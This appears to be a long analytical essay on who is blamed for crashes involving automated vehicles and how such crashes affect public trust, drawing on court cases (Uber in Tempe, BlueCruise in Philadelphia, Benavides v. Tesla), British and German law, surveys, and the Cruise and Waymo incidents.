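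The opposing view bases responsibility on what the person agreed to do. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "role responsibility" for the idea that someone who takes on a job others depend on is answerable for doing it. A lifeguard who reads a novel while a swimmer drowns can't excuse himself by pointing out that most swimmers manage on their own. Uber's safety driver in Tempe had accepted pay and training to watch the road, and the pedestrian had not agreed to take any part in the test.

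This argument holds only to the extent that the person could do the job. Blaming an operator whose attention drifts after half an hour achieves little, because people are bad at staying attentive for that long, but streaming a television programme is a choice. Punishing an operator who does that doesn't require excusing the company that assigned her to work alone and rarely checked on her. Elish's argument is most persuasive where the operator is the only one who faces consequences.

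### How people assign blame

Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) tested whether people blame the human more than the machine. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and was supposed to step in after a mistake. Either driver could be a person or a machine, and in every case the car killed a pedestrian.

In one kind of story, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whoever had made the mistake, human or machine. In the other kind, which resembles the Tempe crash, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to swerve, so both had erred. Here participants blamed the human more than the machine. The table shows how much more, on a 100-point scale. The first three studies combined ratings of blame with ratings of who caused the death.

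| Study | Participants compared | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Plain description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Plain description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing five people and killing one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | A realistic news article | 2.6 |

The difference arose mainly because people blamed the machine less when its partner was human. In the first study, a machine that drove at the pedestrian scored 68 when another machine was monitoring it and 57 when a person was, although it did the same thing in both cases.

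Awad and colleagues concluded that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers and that national safety rules might be needed instead. The tendency to blame the human more than the car is fairly robust, since it appeared in 33 of 40 demographic groups in the last study. But the difference was small among people who resembled the US population. The car scored about 66 and the human less than 3 points higher, which is a weak basis for predicting what twelve jurors will do after weeks of evidence.

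People can also blame automated vehicles too much. Julian De Freitas, a marketing professor at Harvard, and colleagues studied crashes in which the automated vehicle was not at fault, for example because another driver had hit it. Participants focused on the fact that the person inside had not been in control. They imagined that this person would have handled the situation better if driving, and so they held the company liable. People don't reason this way about an ordinary car that another driver hits, so a company could face claims over crashes it did nothing to cause.

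Once a car needs no human driver, most of the blame for a crash moves to manufacturers and governments. The 396 participants in *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* blamed both heavily and users only a little. But Zhai reports in *Not in Control, but Liable?* that people still hold occupants of driverless cars partly responsible, because they expect occupants to foresee the possible consequences of using one.

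### Tempe: one guilty plea

The criminal case in Tempe ended much as Elish's theory predicts. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash.

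Prosecutors had concrete, easily understood evidence against the operator, including the video, the streaming records and a police finding that she could have avoided the crash had she been watching. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the programme and had been looking at work messages. Because of her plea, no jury considered that account or the argument that Uber had given her a job people do badly.

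The prosecutor did not explain in detail why Uber was not charged. A case against the company probably had no chance of success, according to the University of York's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, which notes that under British law, for example, a company can be guilty of corporate manslaughter only if senior managers were at fault. Uber had removed safeguards through separate decisions, each with a plausible reason. The timing also helped the company, because the NTSB published its findings on Uber's weak supervision in November 2019, eight months after the prosecutor's decision.

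### Philadelphia: a drink-driving case

The driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash faces charges that include homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence and involuntary manslaughter. She has not been convicted, and Newsday (2026) reported at the end of March that the case had no trial date.

At a preliminary hearing, prosecutors relied on Dimple Patel's positive breath test, her speed and a photograph from the car's monitoring camera. Fox 29's *Dimple Patel, woman accused of driving drunk in hands-free mode, killing 2* reports that a toxicologist put her blood alcohol at 0.15%, almost twice the legal limit. Her lawyer disputes the figure because the toxicologist calculated it from a sample taken hours later. The judge dismissed an evidence-tampering charge because police could not prove who had put her phone into "lost mode", and sent the other charges to trial.

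One piece of testimony suggests that courts may understand these systems poorly. Fox 29 reported that a police corporal testified that hands-free driving works only with both hands on the wheel. Either he or the report was wrong, since BlueCruise is a hands-free system.

The legal dispute is likely to concern causation. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Philadelphia Woman Driving Partially Automated Mustang Mach-E Charged After Deadly Crash* quotes the defence lawyer as saying that Pennsylvania law requires "that the DUI caused the homicide." He can argue that the car was driving and failed to brake. Prosecutors can reply that BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, so the driver was responsible for noticing stopped cars, and that alcohol need not be the only cause.

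The NTSB named the driver's impairment and distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and her speed and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as contributing factors. Safety investigators can name several factors because they are looking for everything worth fixing. A criminal court has to decide whether one defendant is guilty of particular offences, so it may convict the driver without considering Ford's part.

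### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil court can divide responsibility, as a Miami jury did in August 2025. The case arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019, when George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

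The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's bill follows from that split, with amounts in millions of dollars:

| | Benavides's death | Angulo's injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation set by the jury | 59.0 | 70.0 | 129.0 |
| Tesla's 33% | 19.5 | 23.1 | 42.6 |
| McGee's 67% | 39.5 | 46.9 | 86.4 |
| Punitive damages, Tesla only | – | – | 200.0 |

Tesla owes about $243 million. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share of the award. He had already settled with the plaintiffs.

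Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash by blaming the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver in that case had been drinking and was on the plaintiffs' side, whereas Benavides was a bystander. A jury may think a careless driver deserves nothing and still want someone to compensate the person he hit.

According to the law firm Singleton Schreiber, the jury faulted Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and for monitoring their attention inadequately. McGee, the driver, was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and Tesla argued that this made him responsible for the crash. But if a company can foresee that drivers will stop watching the road, that is partly a reason for it to monitor them better.

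Missing data probably hurt Tesla too. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had repeatedly denied having certain records from the crash, but a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered them. Tesla replied that the plaintiffs had invented a story blaming the car when the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

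Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending on 9 November, when Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla blamed the crash on McGee's recklessness, not on a defect. A manufacturers' association supports Tesla, saying carmakers should not be punished for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang (2026), in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*).

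Tesla may owe less even if it is still held at fault. ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation if it does not overturn the verdict. This limit would cut the punitive award by more than a third, to $128 million, if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. If the court counts the full compensation, the limit would be $387 million and the award would not change.

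Settlements may keep other cases from reaching a jury. In September 2026, Tesla settled a case about an Autopilot crash involving a fire truck just before the case reached a jury, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026).

### What the name promises

The Benavides plaintiffs argue that the word "Autopilot" misled McGee about how safe the feature was, as Curley (2026) reported in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

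In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles largely adopted the findings of an administrative judge, who had ruled that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers. The judge recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its wording before the sales suspension began. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. In February 2026 the department said that Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and it did not suspend Tesla's licences.

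Tesla objected that no customer had complained. That is a weak defence, since customers may not realise they have been misled, and surveys suggest that a system's name affects what drivers think is safe. IIHS gave about 2,000 drivers the names of five Level 2 systems without saying who made them. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Six percent thought napping would be safe with Autopilot, and 3% thought so for the others.

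The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, had two groups of people drive the same car, telling one group that it had "AutonoDrive" and the other that it had "DriveAssist". The AutonoDrive group more often believed that the car would deal with hazards it could not handle. But the groups also received different briefings, one stressing the system's abilities and the other its limits, so the name alone may not explain the result.

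Experience with a system can shape how drivers see it more than its name does. In a later IIHS survey of owners, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The name Super Cruise suggests less autonomy than Autopilot, but the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Renaming a system is worthwhile and cheap, but it probably has less effect than changing what the system allows drivers to do.

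### Immunity in Britain, a continuing duty in Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government has yet to bring fully into force, is meant to settle who is responsible before a crash happens. Under the Act, a regulator authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely without a person monitoring them. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who commits no offence through the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. If the car runs a red light or hits someone during that time, the company behind it has to answer to the regulator.

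If the car needs the user to drive, it issues a transition demand, or takeover request. The immunity continues until the user takes control or the demand expires. A user who ignores the demand legally becomes the driver when it expires, even without controlling the car, but the car must still deal safely with the user's failure to take over.

The protection covers driving only. The user must stay fit to drive, so someone as drunk as prosecutors say the Philadelphia driver was could still face charges. The protection also does not apply to Level 2 systems such as BlueCruise, which Britain allows on motorways but whose drivers remain responsible throughout. The Act makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself.

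In Germany, the person who switches on a Level 3 system is still legally the driver. Since 2017, this driver has been allowed to look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals a takeover request. The driver must also take over after realising that the system can no longer work as intended, or when obvious circumstances should have made this clear. Users in Britain have no equivalent duty to notice problems without a takeover request. The German rule therefore gives a court more room to blame a driver who was reading and failed to notice, say, a sudden snowstorm.

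In Germany and Britain, victims can claim compensation before anyone settles who was responsible for the crash. In Germany they can claim from the vehicle's keeper without proving fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. In Britain, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay first when an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. German law also requires the car to record when control passed between the driver and the system and when the car issued a takeover request, so the parties are less likely to need a forensic expert to establish which was driving.

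### What each rule encourages

Blaming the driver alone gives drivers a reason to put the phone away, but it cannot make them better at watching for rare events. It also gives the company little reason to help them. For example, a better attention monitor might cost a company $10 million and prevent crashes that cause $20 million of harm. If drivers bear all the liability, the company saves nothing by fitting the monitor. If the company pays for 33% of the harm, it saves $6.6 million, which is still less than the monitor costs, and it gains only if it pays for more than half.

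Punitive damages brought Tesla's total in the Benavides case to almost twice the $129 million that the jury set for the harm itself. That looks excessive for one crash, though it is easier to defend if many similar crashes never lead to a claim, because the company then avoids paying for most of the harm. But punitive damages are hard to predict, and a company can't sensibly base design decisions on an amount that might be zero or $200 million.

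Moving all liability to the manufacturer, as the British Act roughly does for traffic offences, gives the job of preventing crashes to the party that can change every car. The BBC Science Focus opinion article *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* favours it for this reason. But companies may then choose not to sell such cars. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, call manufacturers' worries about liability one of the greatest roadblocks to deployment, and S&P Global listed liability among the reasons for the retreat from Level 3. If juries also blame companies for crashes that their cars did not cause, a system safer than a human driver could still be too expensive to offer.

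Awad and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the machine to be blamed might learn not to correct its errors. This would be dangerous in a Level 2 car, which depends on those corrections, so extending British immunity to drivers of such cars would be a mistake.

If responsibility passes to the driver when the car asks them to take over, a manufacturer could save money by having the car make that request as soon as a crash looked likely, even if the driver had as little time to respond as the operator in Tempe. The British Act guards against this by requiring the request to give the user enough time to respond.

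## What early crashes and near-misses did to public trust

Courts often take years to decide who was responsible for a crash, but people decide much sooner whether they would ride in that kind of car and whether their city should allow it.

Pollsters measure at least three kinds of trust. Stated fear is how afraid people say they would be in a self-driving car. Willingness to ride is whether they would get in, which researchers can measure by asking people or counting passengers. Political support is whether people want officials to let such vehicles operate, and on what conditions.

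The same person can give different answers to the three questions. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an analysis of survey responses from 4,631 American adults. People with more education and income were more willing to ride in driverless cars, but also more likely to expect the cars to disrupt jobs and widen inequality. Such a person might ride in robotaxis and still vote for a politician who wants to restrict them.

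### Stated fear since 2017

The best-known American series of surveys on fear of self-driving cars comes from AAA, a federation of motoring clubs. AAA (2017) described one of its questions as whether drivers were comfortable with the idea of riding in a self-driving car. By 2019 it described the question as whether they feared riding in one. Both descriptions are AAA's summaries, and respondents may have heard different wording. The published results divide people into those who would trust the car, those who would be afraid and those who are unsure.

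| Survey | Afraid | Would trust it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | – | – |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | – |
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| January 2019 | 71% | – | – |
| January 2020 (new method) | About 60% | 12% | 28% |
| 2022 | 55% | – | – |
| 2023 | 68% | – | – |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| January 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% |

The first two figures come from Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), and those for 2022 to 2024 come from Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) gives the breakdown for January 2025, the latest edition in the table.

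The table combines results from two survey methods, so it can't be read as one continuous series. AAA (2019) interviewed people by telephone, but the following year AAA switched to a panel whose members mostly answer online. AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warns that its results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The difference shows in the share of people who were unsure, which was 7% in April 2018 and 28% in 2020, perhaps because it is easier to tick "unsure" on a screen than to say it to an interviewer. The apparent fall in fear from 71% to about 60% could therefore be due entirely to the new method.

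The public can also fear driverless cars while trusting less automated systems too much. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that in 2023, when 68% of drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision. That expectation is more dangerous than the fear because people who hold it can already buy a Level 2 car.

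### How much of the 2018 rise was due to Tempe

The share of drivers who were afraid of self-driving vehicles rose from 63% in December 2017 to 73% in April 2018. According to The Detroit Bureau, AAA conducted the second poll on 5 to 8 April, less than three weeks after Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. AAA surveyed 1,014 people, with a margin of error of 4 points. If the December poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The 10-point rise is therefore too large to be explained by sampling error, though the true rise could have been from about 4 to 16 points.

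AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) attributed the rise in fear of autonomous vehicles to high-profile crashes. The rise was largest among millennials, from 49% to 64%. But the poll cannot separate the effect of the Tempe crash from that of other news. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot also crashed in California that March, killing its driver, and Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* lists both deaths as causes.

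The December figure may also have been unusually low. Fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017 for no obvious reason, and after the Tempe crash it was still below its early 2017 level. It also rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, more than in the months around Tempe, although no single crash in that period attracted as much attention. Some of the 2018 rise might therefore have happened without the Tempe crash.

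To attribute a change in opinion to a crash, researchers need to ask similar people the same question in the same way shortly before and after it. They also need to estimate how opinion would have changed without the crash. They can take a survey that was already under way and compare people who answered just before the crash with people who answered just after. They can also use polls from both periods to compare a city where the crash dominated the news with similar cities where it didn't. AAA's April poll meets the first requirement fairly well but has no comparison group. Most likely, the two deaths raised fear, though probably by less than the full 10 points, and much of the increase lasted until January 2019.

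### Willingness to ride

Surveys of willingness to ride are harder to compare over time because nearly every pollster asks a different question. Soon after the 2018 deaths, Brookings found that 21% of adult internet users were inclined to ride in a self-driving car and 61% were not. In the analysis that KPBS describes, more than 62% said they would not want to. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 53% of drivers in AAA's 2025 survey would not choose a robotaxi. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43% not at all comfortable.

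These survey results are hard to compare because "would not choose" and "would be uncomfortable" are answers to different questions. Many people take flights that make them uncomfortable, for example. The results therefore don't establish that opinion improved until 2025 and then collapsed after the robotaxi incidents of that winter.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has asked drivers a consistent set of questions every summer since 2019, which makes its trend more useful. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars, and more comfortable with automated trains and subways. They also came to prefer Level 2 systems, which they saw as safer. However, the analysis includes only drivers who knew something about automation. That group presumably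 grew as the technology spread, so later surveys may include warier people whom the early ones left out.

Waymo still reported growth in paid rides, from more than 100,000 a week in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025 and 400,000 in February 2026. It can grow while most of the country is afraid of its cars because it needs only a small minority of residents in a few cities to become regular customers. Ridership also depends on fleet size, service area and price, so it is a poor measure of trust, but the growth does show that alarming news did not drive Waymo's customers away in large numbers.

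### Whether riding raises trust

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. The table sets Pew's results beside two other surveys from 2026. One, reported in Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*, covers 8,567 adults. The other is by Cox Automotive, which provides services to car dealers, and its figures come from Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) and Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*.

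| Survey | Have ridden | Result among riders | Result among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 5% | 40% extremely or very comfortable | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | 7% | 72% somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 21% |
| Cox | 18% | 83% say riding improved their view | – |

Riders may be more comfortable with driverless cars because comfortable people are the ones who choose to ride. In Batur and Pendyala's figures, about 5% of all adults are comfortable and have ridden, and another 20% are comfortable but haven't. So roughly one in five comfortable people has tried a driverless car, compared with about one in forty of everyone else. If riding changed nobody's mind, comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely as others to try it. That does not seem far-fetched for a service that people have to seek out and pay for.

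Cox's 83% is better evidence in one respect, because it describes change in the same people. But it relies on their memory of what they used to think, and leaves out anyone too frightened to ride. Cox's share of riders also looks too high. Eighteen percent of American adults is about 48 million people, but Waymo had given only about 20 million rides in total by early 2026, many of them to repeat customers. Later growth and other companies' rides narrow the gap, but some respondents may have counted a ride in a friend's Tesla.

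Surveying people before and after a ride avoids relying on their memory of how much they trusted the car beforehand. In *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?* (2018), Zhigang Xu and colleagues gave 300 students a ride in an automated car on a test track and found that they trusted it more afterwards. Students on a closed track are a receptive group, though, and they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A city could get better evidence by offering free rides to randomly chosen residents and later surveying everyone, including those who turned the offer down.

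Familiarity with less automated technology is also associated with trust. AAA (2019) found that drivers whose cars had features such as lane keeping or automatic emergency braking were about 68% more likely to trust those features than drivers whose cars lacked them. Buyers may have chosen the features because they already trusted them.

Evidence on whether living near robotaxis builds trust is mixed. GrowSF, a San Francisco political group, reported that 67% of the city's voters supported driverless taxis in July 2025, up from 44% in 2023. If those figures are right, support rose in the city that had seen the most incidents. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo also operates, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of 1,280 residents were sceptical of the cars' safety and only 5% had recently used one. Seeing the cars every day has evidently not won over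 the whole county, but without an earlier figure it is unclear whether residents are warier than they used to be.

### Why people demand more of machines than of drivers

Many people who fear driverless cars would not accept one that was only as safe as a human driver. In Cox's survey, 64% of those who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted robotaxis to be "significantly safer" than a human driver.

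Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, tried to put a number on this demand. They gave 499 people in China a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving vehicles, without asking anyone to compare the two. Participants saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether they would accept each one. The researchers then worked as follows:

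1. For each type of vehicle, they plotted the share of people who accepted a risk against the logarithm of its frequency.
2. They fitted a line to each set of points.
3. They chose a level of acceptance, such as 50%, and read off the risk at which each line reached it.
4. They divided the risk for human-driven vehicles by the risk for self-driving ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each tenfold cut in risk wins over another 20% of people, and that at equal risk, acceptance is 13 percentage points lower for self-driving vehicles than for human-driven ones. A self-driving vehicle would then have to be 10^(13/20), or about 4.5, times as safe to win the same acceptance. The actual figure for deaths was four to five times.

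In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Averaged over several levels of acceptance, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries.

The same data give a reason not to take these answers literally. The next table compares the risk that half the participants would accept with the actual risk on the roads.

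| Road deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 85 | 188 |
| Half would accept, human-driven vehicles | 10 | 2.1 |
| Half would accept, self-driving vehicles | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Half the Korean respondents rejected any risk from ordinary traffic above about an eighth of the risk they actually live with. In China, the actual risk was almost ninety times the equivalent limit. People evidently tolerate far more danger than they call acceptable in a questionnaire, because they need to get to work. The ratio between the risks they accept from driverless and ordinary vehicles is more informative than either absolute figure, but it could also shrink if driverless taxis became the cheapest way home.

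In a further experiment to explain the gap, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average human driver. The students trusted the self-driving car less, and this lower trust, rather than fear or dread, explained why they found its risks less acceptable. In another study in the series, however, both low trust and negative feelings helped to explain why people were unwilling to ride. Persuading people that a self-driving car is safe might therefore lead them to accept it on the road but not to ride in it.

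*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants and attributes the high safety demands to two known biases. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to prefer a person's judgement to a machine's even when the machine does better. The other is the better-than-average effect, in which people overrate their own driving. The researchers found that the safer people believe themselves to be as drivers, the more safety they require of the car. The biases proved hard to overcome, and the researchers suggest that companies may be wrong to emphasise safety so much when promoting the cars.

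Some of this demand is reasonable, however. A small share of drivers, including drunk drivers, cause a disproportionate share of crashes. If a tenth of drivers caused half of all crashes, the rest would crash at only 56% of the average rate, and a self-driving car would need to be 1.8 times as safe as average to match them. A sober, careful driver may therefore have good reason to turn down a car that is only slightly safer than average.

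Policy researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in 2017 that regulators should allow cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers, because more people would die while regulators waited for near-perfect ones. Liu, Wang and Vincent reply that this policy could backfire, because such cars would still crash often enough to provoke an overreaction. Who is right depends on how people react to real crashes, which a questionnaire can't measure.

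A good safety record does not seem to bring trust automatically. Waymo's driverless cars were about five times as safe as human drivers, by IIHS's count of injury crashes per mile. That is safer than Korean and Chinese participants demanded for injuries. Americans may want even safer cars, but it is at least as likely that most of them have never heard the figure or don't believe it.

### Cruise, October 2023

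Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, is the clearest case of a company losing permission to operate, though the crash that led to it began with another driver's mistake. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, and fled. The taxi braked hard but hit her at nearly 19 mph.

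The taxi stopped with the woman underneath. Its software had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. Clearing the lane is usually the safe response to a minor side impact, so the software pulled the car over without waiting for a remote employee to look. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again, and she suffered severe injuries. A human driver might well have hit her too, but would probably have got out to look before moving the car.

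By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired. Cruise staff met several government bodies that day and intended to show each of them the full video. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company's first written reports to NHTSA left it out, as did its statements to journalists, which focused on the Nissan. The lawyers found poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but no proof that Cruise had intended to deceive them.

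California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part of the video that ended with the first stop, and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine senior managers and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

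| Date | Consequence | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information |
| November 2023 | Recall of 950 cars | The decision to pull over after the collision |
| 2024 | Settlement with the pedestrian, reportedly $8 million to $12 million | The injuries |
| June 2024 | $112,500 penalty from California's utilities commission | Withheld information |
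| September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | A false report to NHTSA |
| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding Cruise's robotaxis | Cost and competition, according to the company |

The official fines were all for the disclosure and came to about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage, but the two causes are harder to separate there because the department cited both.

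The crash alone might have justified a suspension. A car that drives off with someone underneath it is unsafe, and Cruise needed a recall to fix the software. The department was already uneasy and had asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August, after one of its taxis collided with a fire engine. But a software fault can be fixed, and a candid company could have shown the department the video, grounded its cars for a few weeks and asked to return with an update. After the meetings of 3 October, the department had to wonder what else Cruise was leaving out, and a software update couldn't resolve that doubt. Cruise's incomplete disclosure therefore probably turned a pause into a much longer absence, though there is no way to test this.

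Cruise later resumed some driving with people at the wheel but never reopened its driverless service. By the time General Motors gave up, Waymo was carrying well over 100,000 passengers a week. General Motors said that catching up would take too much time and money. That explanation is believable, but Cruise was so far behind partly because it had spent a year off the road.

National poll results barely changed after the Cruise crash. In AAA's surveys, the share of respondents who were afraid of self-driving cars was 68% in early 2023, before the crash, and 66% in 2024, after it. San Franciscans' support for driverless taxis grew over the following two years. Cruise seems to have lost the trust of its regulators, and then of its owner, without much change in Americans' general opinion of driverless cars.

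### Waymo's incidents, 2025 and 2026

Waymo has since had several incidents that could have done similar harm to public trust. On 27 October 2025 one of its cars killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Neighbours built a shrine, and the death drew more sympathy than many human road deaths do. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. Security footage later published by *The New York Times* showed a woman crouching beside the car just before it pulled away, apparently trying to coax the cat out. A human driver would very likely have noticed her.

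The collision in Santa Monica was more serious. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger outside a primary school hit a nine-year-old girl. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road from between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. These findings are preliminary.

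Waymo said its car had braked to under 6 mph before it hit the student, and estimated from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That is a real advantage if the figures are right, but the figures only cover how well the car reacted. According to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough to begin with, next to a primary school at drop-off time.

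Based on Waymo's figures, a slightly lower speed would probably have prevented the collision. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance in which the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. At 15 mph, which was the speed limit 40 feet earlier, the same braking from the same point would have stopped the car before it reached her, and a careful parent might have been driving even more slowly.

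The table compares these incidents and the school-bus passings with the Cruise crash.

| Incident | Harm | Official response | Driverless service afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | Severe injuries | Permits suspended, fines | Ended |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025–26 | No reported injuries | Federal investigations, recall | Continued |
| Waymo, cat, October 2025 | One cat killed | Proposed city resolution | Continued |
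| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | Minor injuries | Two federal investigations | Continued |

Waymo contacted NHTSA on the day of the Santa Monica collision, which fits the view that disclosure decides how much trust a company loses. Comparing this collision with the one in San Francisco cannot prove that view, because the girl in Santa Monica was able to walk away, unlike the woman in San Francisco. If the car had dragged the girl, Waymo might have lost its permits despite calling NHTSA the same day.

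No survey isolates the effect of these incidents on public opinion. Pew's survey began on 17 February and the Los Angeles survey three days later, both after the Santa Monica incident, and neither has a matching survey from before it. In Cox's autumn survey, 55% of Americans said they were open to using robotaxis. There is also no sign that Waymo's expansion stopped. By October 2026, robotaxis from Waymo and others were available in over a dozen American cities, according to Marketplace. Waymo might have grown faster without the incidents, but the school-bus problem has so far led to two software investigations and a recall, and the company has not had to leave any city because of it.

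### Political support

People can be wary of driverless cars and still want officials to allow them under stricter rules. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. Yet 61% said a mandatory minimum safety standard would address their concerns, and 79% wanted standards for the remote staff who guide the vehicles.

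The group campaigns for such rules and paid for the poll, so the questions may favour them. Its highest percentages also leave out everyone without a stated position. For a driverless "vision test", excluding these respondents (about 17%) raises support from 76% to 92%. Even the lower figures are large majorities, however, and in Batur and Pendyala's independent survey, three in four respondents also wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. People who had ridden in a driverless car were just as likely to want this as those who hadn't.

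The same share wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong. AAA had similar findings in 2020, when 72% said this ability would make them feel safer and 69% said the same of a human backup driver, but only 47% said so of rigorous testing and inspections. The Tempe crash happened with a safety driver in the car, which is a reason to doubt that the option of human takeover should reassure people.

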